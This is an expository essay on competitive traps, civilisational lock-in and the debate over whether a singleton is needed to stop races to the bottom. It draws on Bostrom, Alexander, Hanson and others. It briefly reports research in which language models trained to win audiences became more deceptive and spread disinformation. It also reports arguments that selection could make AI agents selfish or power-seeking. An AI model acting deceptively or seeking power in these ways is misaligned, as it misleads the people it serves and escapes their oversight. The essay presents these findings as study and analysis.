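# Competitive lock-in in the long-run future, and whether races to the bottom can be escaped

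## What a competitive trap is and what would make it permanent

A competitive trap, sometimes called a multipolar trap, is a state that nearly everyone in it would leave if all could leave together, but that no one can leave alone without losing out. Familiar examples, such as arms races and overfished seas, are local, and many of them end. Since the late 1990s a handful of economists and philosophers, among them Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom, have asked whether civilisation as a whole could drift into such a state and never get out. The answer depends on how ordinary traps work and what usually ends them.

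### A trap for two players

The simplest trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Most accounts credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or to defect, and neither learns the other's choice beforehand. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses these points, with the row player's score first:

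| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more in both cases, and the other player can reason the same way. So both defect and each earns 1, although both would rather have the 3 they would each earn if both cooperated.

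Mutual defection is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing their own move alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could switch and go from 3 to 5. The argument needs very little to get going. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player has to know only their own payoffs, and the payoffs can stand for any goals at all, unselfish ones included. Two aid agencies fighting over the same donors can get stuck just as two thieves can. (If the same players meet again and again, each can punish the other's past defections, and the reasoning changes.)

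### From two players to many

Economists usually model the larger version as a public goods game. Suppose ten players each hold 10 units, and whatever they put into a common pot is tripled and split equally among all ten. A player who contributes her 10 units gets back 3 of the resulting 30, so she loses 7 units by contributing, whatever the others do. Everyone ends with 30 units if all contribute and 10 if none do. If nine contribute and one doesn't, the holdout ends with 37 and the others with 27 each.

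This game meets three conditions for a many-person dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Per Molander: everyone gains when one more player cooperates, each player does better by defecting, and every switch to cooperation raises the total payoff. Adding players can increase the temptation to defect. With a hundred players, a contributor gets back less than a third of a unit. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks dispute that this is typical. They argue that in realistic cases each extra contribution is worth less than the one before, so the temptation grows with the number of cooperators rather than the size of the group.

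The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* reports that in many published experiments, people cooperate somewhat at first, but cooperation collapses over several rounds as free-riding takes over.

Some many-player traps call for only partial restraint. In Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", herdsmen ruin a shared pasture because each keeps all the income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage. The herdsmen as a group do best with moderate grazing. Banning grazing would go too far, since the pasture would then feed nobody. Larger schemes for ending competition could also restrain people too much.

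A race to the bottom leads competitors into this kind of trap. Each gives up something it values to gain an advantage, until all have given it up and the advantage is gone. For example, if all the mills in a town close on Sundays, one can start opening on Sundays and undercut the rest, who then open too. Market shares return to roughly where they were, but nobody has Sundays off any more. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2014) argues that, in general, when a competition rewards one thing and competitors can get more of it by sacrificing something else they care about, what they sacrifice tends to disappear.

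### Behaviour, values and survivors

Competition can change what actors do, what they want, or who they are. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguished changes in what actors do from changes in who they are. When one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, he said, the others eventually come under pressure and either adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group.

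There is historical evidence that competition changes both how actors behave and which actors survive. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two centuries of data, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states, apparently because governments fear attack or coercion. In that case existing states changed their behaviour, whereas the spread of the sovereign state looks more like one kind of actor replacing others. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argued that territorial states rationalised their economies, for instance by standardising weights and measures, and could therefore wage war more effectively than other kinds of polity. Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* describes how this form of authority displaced its rivals in Europe and then spread across the globe.

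Changes in values are harder to document. One plausible case is the shift from egalitarian norms towards acceptance of hierarchy after people took up farming. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a speculative case, in which the world is run largely by digital minds that copy themselves easily and change to suit their work. Competition among them might favour minds that are more committed to work or more afraid of underperforming.

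Escape is harder once competition has changed what people value as well as how they behave. If only behaviour has changed, the mill owners still want their Sundays off, and a law closing every mill on Sundays would give them what they want. If a new generation of owners sees no point in a day of rest, the law is still possible, but nobody asks for it. The law would also lack supporters if the owners who cared about Sundays went bankrupt early on and the ones who remain never cared. Assadi applies this to civilisation, arguing that even if a later generation manages to halt competition and choose its future deliberately, it will choose with values that competition has already altered.

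If the inhabitants of a world have come to like their situation, it is no longer a trap in the strict sense, because they would not leave even if they could all agree to. Calling it a loss means judging it by someone else's preferences, and a writer who does so has to say whose preferences those are.

### Lock-in and path dependence

The most careful definition of "permanent" comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023). In that paper, an important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction meets this definition. An example closer to competitive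 traps is many independent groups setting off to colonise space in different directions, with coordination among all of them becoming permanently impossible.

Finnveden and colleagues separately define "global value lock-in" as the point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They include lock-in that lasts for millions of years rather than forever, if it substantially affects how good the future is.

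They chose a probability-based definition over an older one by the philosopher Toby Ord, on which key aspects of civilisation become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition leaves open who must find the change impossible. If a society has built its rulers to dislike a certain change, it is unclear whether those rulers "can" make it. They admit that a drawback of the probability-based definition is that it treats a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions much like the settled view of a society that has thought hard and is still willing to listen.

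The philosopher William MacAskill thinks their definition of lock-in is the best available, but he would still rather drop the term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests change is impossible, whereas some of the cases that worry him most involve powerful people who could change course but never will. Defining a locked-in state as one that very probably persists has other problems. A loose standard of persistence includes too much, and a strict one excludes societies stuck in a repeating cycle of boom and bust. Such a definition also misses turning points after which things keep changing. If either the United States or China became the world's dominant power, its form of government might change many times, yet which country had become dominant could still matter enormously. MacAskill also sees no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path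 dependence, the tendency of a process to end up in different places depending on what happened along the way, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

He therefore asks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

The first requirement is hard to apply to competition. Selection pressure is the tendency of whatever spreads or survives better to make up a growing share of a population. If it leads every possible history to the same outcome, that outcome is permanent, but no earlier event locked it in. Finnveden and colleagues list this as a separate view, that Darwinian pressures will drive intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness and the future is basically settled already. Anyone who calls competitive lock-in a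 danger to avert must believe something weaker, that a way out exists now or will exist at some point, and that it could close.

### What usually ends a trap

If an outsider fines each defector in the two-player game 3 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns minus 2, less than the zero for cooperating. Cooperation is now the better move whatever the other player does, even though the players are no wiser or kinder. Any fine above 2 points would have this effect. A government that enforces contracts or bans Sunday milling changes the incentives in the same way. Sometimes the players can impose the penalty themselves. In experiments described by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cooperation became stable once participants could pay to punish free-riders, though the punishments used up much of the gain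 and the arrangement produced a net benefit only after many rounds.

New technology can also end a competitive trap without anyone intending it. A practice that wins at one level of technology may be useless at the next. Farming civilisations displaced hunter-gatherers, for example, and the industrial revolution then transformed those civilisations. Assadi adds that rapid change gives selection little time to work, because the conditions that favour the most competitive set of institutions disappear before it can take over everywhere.

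Neither force reliably pushes in a good direction. While isolated, Japan came close to eliminating guns, one of history's clearest escapes from an arms race. Outsiders then restarted the race. Finnveden and colleagues recount that the Japanese government re-equipped with firearms after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

A trap can be permanent only if both forces are absent. One of them, outside enforcement, is already absent when the trap encloses the whole of civilisation, because nobody exists outside it to impose penalties, unless there are aliens. Great powers, unlike firms, have no higher authority that can make and enforce laws, so their last resort is force. Dafoe (2022) uses the standard term for this condition, anarchy.

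That leaves technology, which may eventually stop advancing. Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which people have discovered nearly everything useful. Assadi argues that if progress stagnates for the long term, practices that are advantageous then could stay advantageous indefinitely. MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay that change would slow well before maturity, as fewer unexplored possibilities remain. Nobody knows how far off maturity is, but the argument depends only on civilisation eventually reaching it.

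But the two absences alone do not make a trap permanent. The people in it might create their own authority, reach an agreement with one another, or find that they can safely ignore their rivals.

### The future nobody chose

Assadi calls the result of failing at all this an evolutionary future, in which competition has produced a world that hardly anyone would have chosen. His test is whether the world differs, persistently and significantly, from what the dominant actors would have made of it if they could have chosen before the competition ran its course.

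Plenty of competition falls outside the definition. Businesses can compete for customers and politicians for votes inside a chosen future, provided that somebody set up the contest deliberately and for a purpose. Assadi also counts a compromise between rival powers as chosen, even if it leaves none of them fully satisfied, because the outcome is within the range they would have accepted. He excludes extinction as well. Failures of cooperation underlie many extinction risks, but his term covers what competition might do to a civilisation that survives.

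The definition is neutral about whether an evolutionary future is good or bad. A chosen future isn't necessarily good either, because the dominant actors are the ones who choose it. For example, a tyrant who conquered the world and remade it to his taste would have prevented an evolutionary future.

The bad case is called value erosion. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, observed that developers racing to build advanced AI have a reason to cut corners on safety. He argued more generally that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice that value. His possible present-day examples were privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he suggested, the forms of life that proliferate might be ones that lock in bad values. Assadi uses the term for the loss itself, when competition has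 permanently and drastically curtailed humanity's potential. An evolutionary future could contain much that is worthwhile and still count as value erosion if it fell far enough short of what was possible.

Two centuries of fierce economic and military competition have coincided with longer and freer lives, which seems to count against the idea of a competitive trap. Dafoe replies that this may have been luck. In his account, industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and knowledge economies rewarded educated, free workers, so states that treated their citizens well grew strong. If machines come to replace labour instead of complementing it, and governments need their citizens' support less, the coincidence could end. This is a conjecture, and Dafoe says the mechanisms need much more work, but it does weaken any simple extrapolation from the recent past.

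### Three ways to prevent it

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on legitimate force to ban practices that confer an advantage but that nearly everyone would regret. Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Assadi finds the historical trend ambiguous, since political units have grown larger but no state has ever ruled the whole world. The political theorist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that rivalry under anarchy makes war ever more destructive and so pushes states, stage by stage, towards a single one. If he is right, competition between states will eventually end.

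The second condition is strong coordination among many powers, who agree to forgo certain advantages and enforce the agreement without a ruler above them. The main difficulty is the commitment problem, because a party may sincerely want an agreement today but have no way to bind its future self to it. The boundary between this kind of coordination and world government is blurry. Assadi says he cannot tell whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or several.

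The third is a strong defensive advantage. If holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them, a community can live as it likes without joining its rivals' race. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. Such a community needs no agreement with its rivals, but a defensive advantage doesn't prevent competition within its borders.

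None of the three is sufficient to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government might permit the race even though it could stop it, or it might last a million years and then break up, with most of the future still to come. But Assadi finds it difficult to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided without at least one of them. On that basis, he offers a formula that readers can fill in with their own probabilities, and he endorses no particular figure.

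Most views on whether civilisation can escape the trap can be sorted by these conditions. Those who think only a central authority can bring about an escape are relying on the first condition and doubt that the other two will hold. Those who favour binding agreements think the commitment problem can be solved. People who would let competition continue tend to reject the premise that an unchosen future is a bad one, or fear a world government more. The remaining view, that humane values can survive competition, fits these conditions least well. Assadi allows for one version of it under defensive advantage, in which groups with unusual values might compete as hard as anyone for now and turn to what they care about once they are safe from attack. But if humane values put a competitor at little or no disadvantage, they could last without a world government, binding agreements or a defensive advantage.

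## The case that unchecked competition ends badly and needs a central authority

The case for a central authority starts from the suspicion that humane values put a competitor at a disadvantage. Nick Bostrom made that case in 2004, in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argued that nobody has good grounds for assuming such values will survive, though he didn't claim to know they would lose. He also argued that the loss could be nearly total, and that under certain conditions only a singleton could prevent it. Ten years later Alexander came to a similar conclusion, starting instead from everyday traps and asking what holds them in check.

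### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, after the incurably optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will continue in much the same direction as it has so far. Evolution turned unconscious life into creatures with language and reason, and culture and technology then made billions of those creatures healthier and richer within a few centuries.

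Bostrom replies that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life dies out before producing observers on all but one in a million of the planets where it arises. Every observer would still live on one of the exceptions and look back on an unbroken run of success, so that run is poor evidence that success was likely. But this reasoning only covers the steps that had to happen before anyone could ask whether success was likely. People could already ask that in 1700, so the reasoning gives no grounds for dismissing the gains of the last three centuries as luck.

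His other objection does apply to those gains. Even if past progress was more or less inevitable, the conditions that produced it can change, and a trait that helped its owners in one environment may harm them in the next.

Natural selection can act on firms, customs and computer programs as well as genes. It requires only that individuals differ, that they pass on their characteristics, and that some variants spread faster than others, conditions that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. A related work, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), applies the argument to AI agents and concludes that selfish behaviour could spread among them without any engineer intending it.

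### Mindless outsourcers, and all work and no fun

Bostrom describes two futures in which technology and complexity keep increasing while nearly everything of value disappears.

In the first scenario, engineers learn to run human brains as software. These copies, called emulations or uploads, might be just as conscious as the people they came from. Later the engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages standardisation. An upload can now rent an arithmetic module when it needs one instead of doing its own arithmetic. It might then hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to study its goals and manage its affairs. Each purchase makes sense, and uploads that prefer to do everything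 themselves will be less efficient and fall behind.

Bostrom sees no compelling reason to expect the most efficient bundle of abilities to roughly match a human mind in size and structure, though it might. If it doesn't, and if the modules and their networks aren't conscious, the result is a society far more intricate and intelligent than ours that contains nobody whose welfare matters.

In the second future, minds are still conscious but have lost most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy jokes, music, sport, friendship and falling in love because a taste for such things helped their ancestors survive and have children. The same tastes may not help a digital worker. The fittest worker might spend all its time on drab, repetitive tasks that improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

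It is harder to say how such a worker would feel. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warns against imagining ourselves in its place. An owner could adjust a worker's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so it would depend on what was most productive rather than on the working conditions. If joyful eagerness gets the most done, an economy of emulations could be close to paradise. If the best workers are the anxious ones who fixate on avoiding mistakes, it could be far worse than any poverty in history. Bostrom thinks we can infer little from the fact that most people today say they are fairly happy. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy and well liked, and an emulation might have no use for that. In the longer run pleasure and pain could vanish, since there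 may be better ways to motivate an artificial mind. He says repeatedly that he is not predicting the bleak outcome, only arguing that no one has ruled it out.

One reply to the prediction that AI agents will turn selfish is that people will choose AI systems for their usefulness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues along these lines that a desire to dominate is typical of creatures that had to fight one another for resources. AI systems have a different history, so they could reason like humans without wanting power as humans do. This is a fair objection to the prediction, but it doesn't address the replacement of Bostrom's uploads. The modules that replace them dominate nobody and may want nothing, and they spread because customers find them useful.

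### Prosperity as a temporary condition

Today's rich countries are unlike this, since their inhabitants have a good deal of leisure and few children. Bostrom argues that we live in an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which circumstances have changed faster than selection can respond. The desire for sex was once enough to produce plenty of children, but with contraception it no longer is. A strong inherited desire for as many children as possible should therefore spread, but it will spread slowly because human generations are long, and in the meantime economies have grown faster than populations.

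Some groups already behave as the theory predicts. Bostrom (2009) mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman. The sect has grown even though many of its members leave. If present conditions could somehow be frozen, he writes, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated". The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until most people have barely enough to live on.

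More economic growth can postpone that outcome but can't prevent it. A population can grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every period, but Bostrom points out that in the long run resources can grow only polynomially, which is much slower. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of the time it has been expanding. If today's 8 billion people increased by 1% a year, after 10,000 years there would be more than 10<sup>53</sup> people, which is more than 10<sup>41</sup> for every star in the Milky Way. The following 10,000 years would multiply the volume within reach by at most 8 and the population by more than 10<sup>43</sup>.

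So population growth has to end at some point, whether through choice, law or deprivation. Biological humans could go centuries without having to settle which. Emulations would make the question urgent, because anyone who owned the hardware could copy a worker in minutes and would have a reason to keep making copies as long as each one earned more than it cost to run.

### How fast a small disadvantage adds up

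Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one group can outcompete another. The losing group's share of a growing total may shrink, or its absolute numbers may fall to zero.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Call those who still care about things like love and play humane agents. (Bostrom's word is "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing.) Suppose that they begin as 99% of the population, and that their rivals' growth rate is one percentage point a year higher, compounding continuously. After *t* years the ratio of humane agents to rivals is

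99 × e<sup>−0.01*t*</sup>

The ratio reaches 1, meaning the two groups are equal in size, when *t* = ln 99 ÷ 0.01, or after about 460 years. After another 460 years it falls to 1 to 99, so humane agents go from 99% of the population to 1% in about 920 years. With an advantage of only a tenth of a percentage point, the same change would take about 9,200 years, roughly the time since people took up farming.

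Changes in each group's share of the population depend only on the difference between the growth rates. If the number of humane agents grows by 0.5% a year and the number of their rivals by 1.5%, then after 920 years humane agents make up just 1% of the total. But there are 99 times as many of them as at the start, so more people are living humane lives than ever before.

That reassurance holds only while there is room to grow. Once resources run short, each additional rival needs resources that someone else already has. If humane agents can keep their property, they may survive indefinitely as a small minority. If they can't, their numbers will fall as well. Even the milder outcome is a serious loss by Bostrom's standards, because other agents would control nearly all the resources that could have supported good lives and use them for something else.

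The calculation also assumes that the rivals keep the same advantage for nine centuries and that nobody changes sides. Neither has been typical of human history. Religions and political movements win and lose converts within a generation, and new technologies keep changing which habits give an advantage. The example fits best at technological maturity, among minds that can copy their own values exactly.

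### Could play and consciousness earn their keep?

A peacock's tail impresses peahens because it is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that human art, music and humour evolved similarly, as displays of ability that are hard to fake. If future minds also need to prove their quality to partners and employers, competition might preserve these activities, along with the consciousness that seems to go with them.

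One of Bostrom's three replies is that future minds may have ways to prove themselves that use fewer resources. A bank considering a loan already gives more weight to account statements than to an expensive watch. An employer of digital minds could go further and look through their records, test copies of them in simulations, or read their code.

He also doubts that costly displays are worth having just because they are costly. Some are pure waste, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs on the Pacific coast of Canada competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies. Others do harm, such as the bravado that leads to gang killings.

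Finally, even if future minds do produce displays, we can't know whether we would see any value in them. The nightingale's song and the toad's croak both attract mates. Selection favors whatever signals convince the audience, and alien minds might be convinced by something that no human would call art.

These replies weaken the objection but don't refute it. They show that costly signalling *might* fail to protect what we value. That is enough if Bostrom only wants to shake someone's confidence, but it falls far short of showing that play and consciousness will disappear. Beren Millidge makes the optimistic case in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a direct reply to Alexander's essay. He argues that affection, curiosity and indignation at cheats all arose under fierce competition, because groups whose members cooperate can beat individuals who don't. But he says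 this depends on conditions, such as agents having roughly equal power and being unable to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. He allows that AI systems might not meet either condition.

### Alexander's four restraints

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, published on his blog in July 2014, is named after the god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children. Alexander uses the name for whatever makes people give up what they love in order to win. The essay describes fourteen traps, including arms races, cancer, sweatshops and the contest for houses near good schools. Someone in control of the whole system could easily fix each one, but nobody inside it can. In ten of them, competition is intense enough to wear down everyone who refuses to make the sacrifice. In the other four, which include scientific publishing and the US Congress, participants survive comfortably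 enough but keep wasting resources in ways they can all see.

His purest example is an island of rats. The first arrivals have more food than they can eat and spend their spare time making art. A few generations later the island is full. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die each year, so over time it replaces all the artists. Any sect that tries to revive art dies out, and so does any sect that limits its births.

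Real life is plainly better than the island. Alexander attributes this to four things that keep competition from running its course, but he argues that technology could undermine all of them.

Spare resources are one limit on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have plenty of food until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period of plenty. While it lasts, people can spend time on philosophy or music without being driven out by those who don't. Minds that can be copied would use up the surplus very quickly.

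Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave-owner who never let his slaves eat or sleep would get less work out of them, so cruelty stops being profitable before it reaches its worst. Stimulants, tracking devices and robots all weaken this limit. Limits on reproduction matter even more. Members of the Quiverfull movement, Christians who aim for very large families, have calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is correct (they would reach about 57%), but children grow up and change their minds. If 80% of them leave, as the movement's own writers say happens among very religious families generally, each couple raises only 1.6 who stay, and the movement shrinks. Copied minds would start with their original's convictions, so neither a long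 childhood nor members leaving would slow their growth.

Competition is also less harmful when winning requires giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may be desperate to cut costs, but it has to sell coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Alexander calls this alignment one of civilisation's greatest advances, but a fragile one. If the owners discover a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers who have no way of knowing, competition no longer gives them a reason to protect customers' health. If five people apply for every job, wages fall. If a robot can pick the coffee, the business no longer has to consider workers' wishes. Similarly, in politics, whatever wins votes without improving people's lives will tend to crowd out policies that would improve lives but not win votes.

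There is now some experimental evidence of this kind of uncoupling. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Their results, each measured against the models before this training, were:

| What the models competed for | Gain | What else rose |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Vote share | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
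| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even when the models had instructions to stick to the truth. Because the audiences were simulated, the figures are weak evidence of how real buyers or voters would react over time, when they might learn to distrust the winners or demand laws against them. But El and Zou do show that a model can get modestly better at pleasing an audience while serving it worse, without anyone intending to deceive it.

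The remaining restraint is coordination. Laws backed by force are the most familiar kind, but Alexander also counts guilds, religions, friendships, and students' contempt for classmates who cheat. Technology hurts in some ways, but it also helps people find one another and organise. He fears that coordination works only when the people coordinating have most of the power. People are also building payment and trade systems that no government could control, which might look unwise if engineered viruses cause a few disasters. And if somebody creates a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity, no human coalition will still have most of the power.

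Alexander argues that all four restraints will be lost by default unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it. His examples support only the weaker claim that each *can* fail. Technology has often strengthened them. It has multiplied spare resources for two centuries, and contraception has done more to hold down population than any physical limit. Much of his pessimism therefore depends on two inventions, minds that can be copied and machines that can do all human work. These would differ from earlier technologies because they would remove the biological limit on reproduction and employers' need for people at about the same time.

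### Two problems that look alike

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, that Alexander treats two different problems as one. This is another weakness of the essay, and it affects what the remedy should be.

In an ordinary competitive trap, such as an arms race, nobody wants to race for its own sake. Better technology for monitoring and enforcing promises might make agreement easier.

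Carlsmith thinks the other problem is harder. He describes agents he calls locusts, who value nothing except growing and consuming as fast as possible. They would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A civilisation that wants to do anything else with its galaxies would not make that trade. Even a machine that only wants to make paperclips would gain from a truce, because it needs the material. No one can offer locusts a deal to stop, because they already have what they want. Locusts are an extreme case, but he sees a general pressure in their direction, since agents who come to value power for its own sake may gain an edge over those who want it for some further purpose.

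On this account, agreement among all the parties can end an arms race but can't restrain an agent that prefers the race, so somebody has to prevent such agents from arising or stop them from growing powerful. This supports a central authority better than most of Alexander's examples do, because firms and governments caught in a trap would usually be glad to get out of it together. The argument is also more speculative, since no such "locusts" exist and whether wasteful haste would win a race through space depends on unsettled physics.

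### Changing what is fit

If humane agents would lose an open contest, Bostrom sees only two remedies. One is to prevent more competitive variants from appearing. The other is to change the conditions of the contest so that humane traits become the fittest.

He doesn't think prevention would be enough. Digital minds could eliminate accidental mutations by checking every copy for errors. But people already differ in how much they care about leisure, art or love, and in how much they would give up to get ahead. Some would alter themselves on purpose if it gave them an advantage. In the example above, the rivals' starting share of just 1% made no difference in the end, and a prevention programme that was 99% successful would still have left them with that share. To do better, the authorities would have to supervise every act of copying and self-modification everywhere, and they would block harmless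 experiments along with dangerous ones.

Changing which traits are fit doesn't require such thorough control, because fitness depends on the surroundings as well as on the trait. A government could change those surroundings, as a fine does in the prisoner's dilemma. It could tax agents who have given up everything except productivity and use the money to subsidise those who still spend time on friendship or music. It could also limit copying, and it wouldn't have to ban anyone. In the example, a tax that cut the rivals' growth by one percentage point a year would hold humane agents at 99% of the population indefinitely, and a slightly heavier tax would shrink the rivals' share.

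The tax slows growth, however. Bostrom argues that a power governing only part of the world couldn't sustain it, because competition would then operate between territories instead of between individuals. Suppose that one country adopts the tax and grows by 2% a year, while an equally large neighbour does without and grows by 3%. After 460 years the neighbour is 99 times as big. Long before that, the first country would have had to drop the policy or accept having little influence. Alexander says the same of any community that tries to isolate itself. It can be overwhelmed from outside, join the race to the bottom, or spend more and more of its wealth on defence.

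Bostrom concludes that controlling evolution requires a singleton, an authority with no competitors, because only such an authority escapes competitive pressure. A singleton can be less productive than possible because no rival can take advantage. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a region that falls behind will eventually lose its independence. A small, humane country with a strong defensive advantage could keep its subsidies, but that would not change what happened everywhere else.

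### The forms a singleton could take

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. The machine might only guarantee security and enforce a few background rules, and people might hardly notice it from day to day. A singleton could also contain many different independent groups pursuing their own ends, as liberal democracies do now.

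A singleton need not have a government. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count them together as a singleton. He would also count a universal moral code that enforced itself. Such a code might require its followers to favor one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check who else has, anyone still outside does better by joining. The code could then spread to everyone, and if it were demanding enough, it would direct the whole society as effectively as a ruler.

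Because "singleton" is defined so broadly, the claim that only a singleton can control evolution is weaker than it sounds. On Bostrom's account, the trait common to all singletons is the ability to solve global coordination problems, so saying that one is needed comes close to saying that the problem is global and somebody has to solve it. People who would rather rely on agreements among rivals could accept that, provided the agreements covered everyone and held. The disagreement is over whether anything short of a supreme power could make them hold.

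Under Bostrom's definition, however, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach, because it would still compete with them. If large numbers of colonists set out without a common authority, as in Robin Hanson's model of a race through space, it might be too late to establish one.

Alexander writes that the only way to stop competition from eroding human values is to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe who cares about them. He considers monarchy, since a king who has permanently won has no rivals to please, but sets it aside partly because everyone would then depend on one man's whims. Actual monarchs also face competition, since they have to keep generals and courtiers happy. His hope is a superintelligence with human values that improves itself so fast that it can suppress all competitors. This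 would require one AI to pull far ahead of all the others. Millidge considers that unlikely, because extra intelligence seems to bring diminishing returns in most areas, and he expects many AI systems to compete in some sort of balance. If he is right, no AI will become a Gardener by outpacing the rest, and a singleton would have to come about through politics.

### Bostrom's caveats

Bostrom is much more cautious than Alexander. *The Future of Human Evolution* presents its two dystopias as possibilities and assigns no probability to either. It concludes only that a singleton is necessary if unguided evolution would lead somewhere terrible, and it leaves open whether it would.

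*What is a Singleton?* also lists several drawbacks. The most serious is that a bad singleton, such as a global tyranny, would ruin a whole civilisation at once, with no healthier societies outside to rescue or replace it. Some kinds would add layers of bureaucracy that could outweigh the benefits of coordination. Trying to create a singleton by force, while other powers were still strong enough to resist, could itself be catastrophic. The paper adds that trying to prevent one could also be dangerous in some situations.

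Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would eventually form a singleton, which might then be perpetually stable. He extrapolated from the historical growth of political units, though Assadi finds that trend ambiguous. He also noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars, so another disaster might build support for something stronger. Better surveillance and lie detection would make central control easier, while wider use of encryption would make it harder.

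Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned, but he stresses how alarming the means would be. They might include bans on creating certain kinds of mind, and enforced limits on reproduction, technology or settlement in space. He compares a power that did this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. He is also unsure whether such control would work. Selection happens at many levels, among ideas and departments as well as states, and a government that suppressed it at every level might also end learning and discovery.

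In the excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that if a competitive world might turn out either well or badly, it would be very valuable for someone to be able to step in if it began to go wrong. Keeping that option open would be less drastic than directing evolution from the start. But whoever held this power in reserve would need to be stronger than all the competitors combined, and to remain so for as long as the competition lasted.

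## The case for letting competition continue

Any power strong enough to halt competition would itself be a danger, and some writers fear it more than they fear competition. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued this at greatest length. He accepts much of the pessimists' forecast, and expects selection to return, wages to fall towards subsistence and many present-day values to fade. But he doubts that this would be a catastrophe and thinks preventing it would do more harm than good.

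### The dream time

In *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argues, like Bostrom, that economic growth can't outpace population forever. Even if total income doubled once a century, after a million years it would be about 10<sup>3000</sup> times as large, but the galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. He expects most people to end up living near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it, though he adds that they would be "basically happy".

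Hanson thinks these descendants would find us strange but hunter-gatherers familiar, because hunter-gatherers also lived in scattered communities, with slow growth and habits that suited their surroundings. In Aboriginal belief, the "dreamtime" is the age in which the world's values and laws took shape. Hanson applies the word to the present because people now act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive, and are rich enough to survive anyway. For example, they buy medicine that doesn't make them healthier and have far fewer children than they could support.

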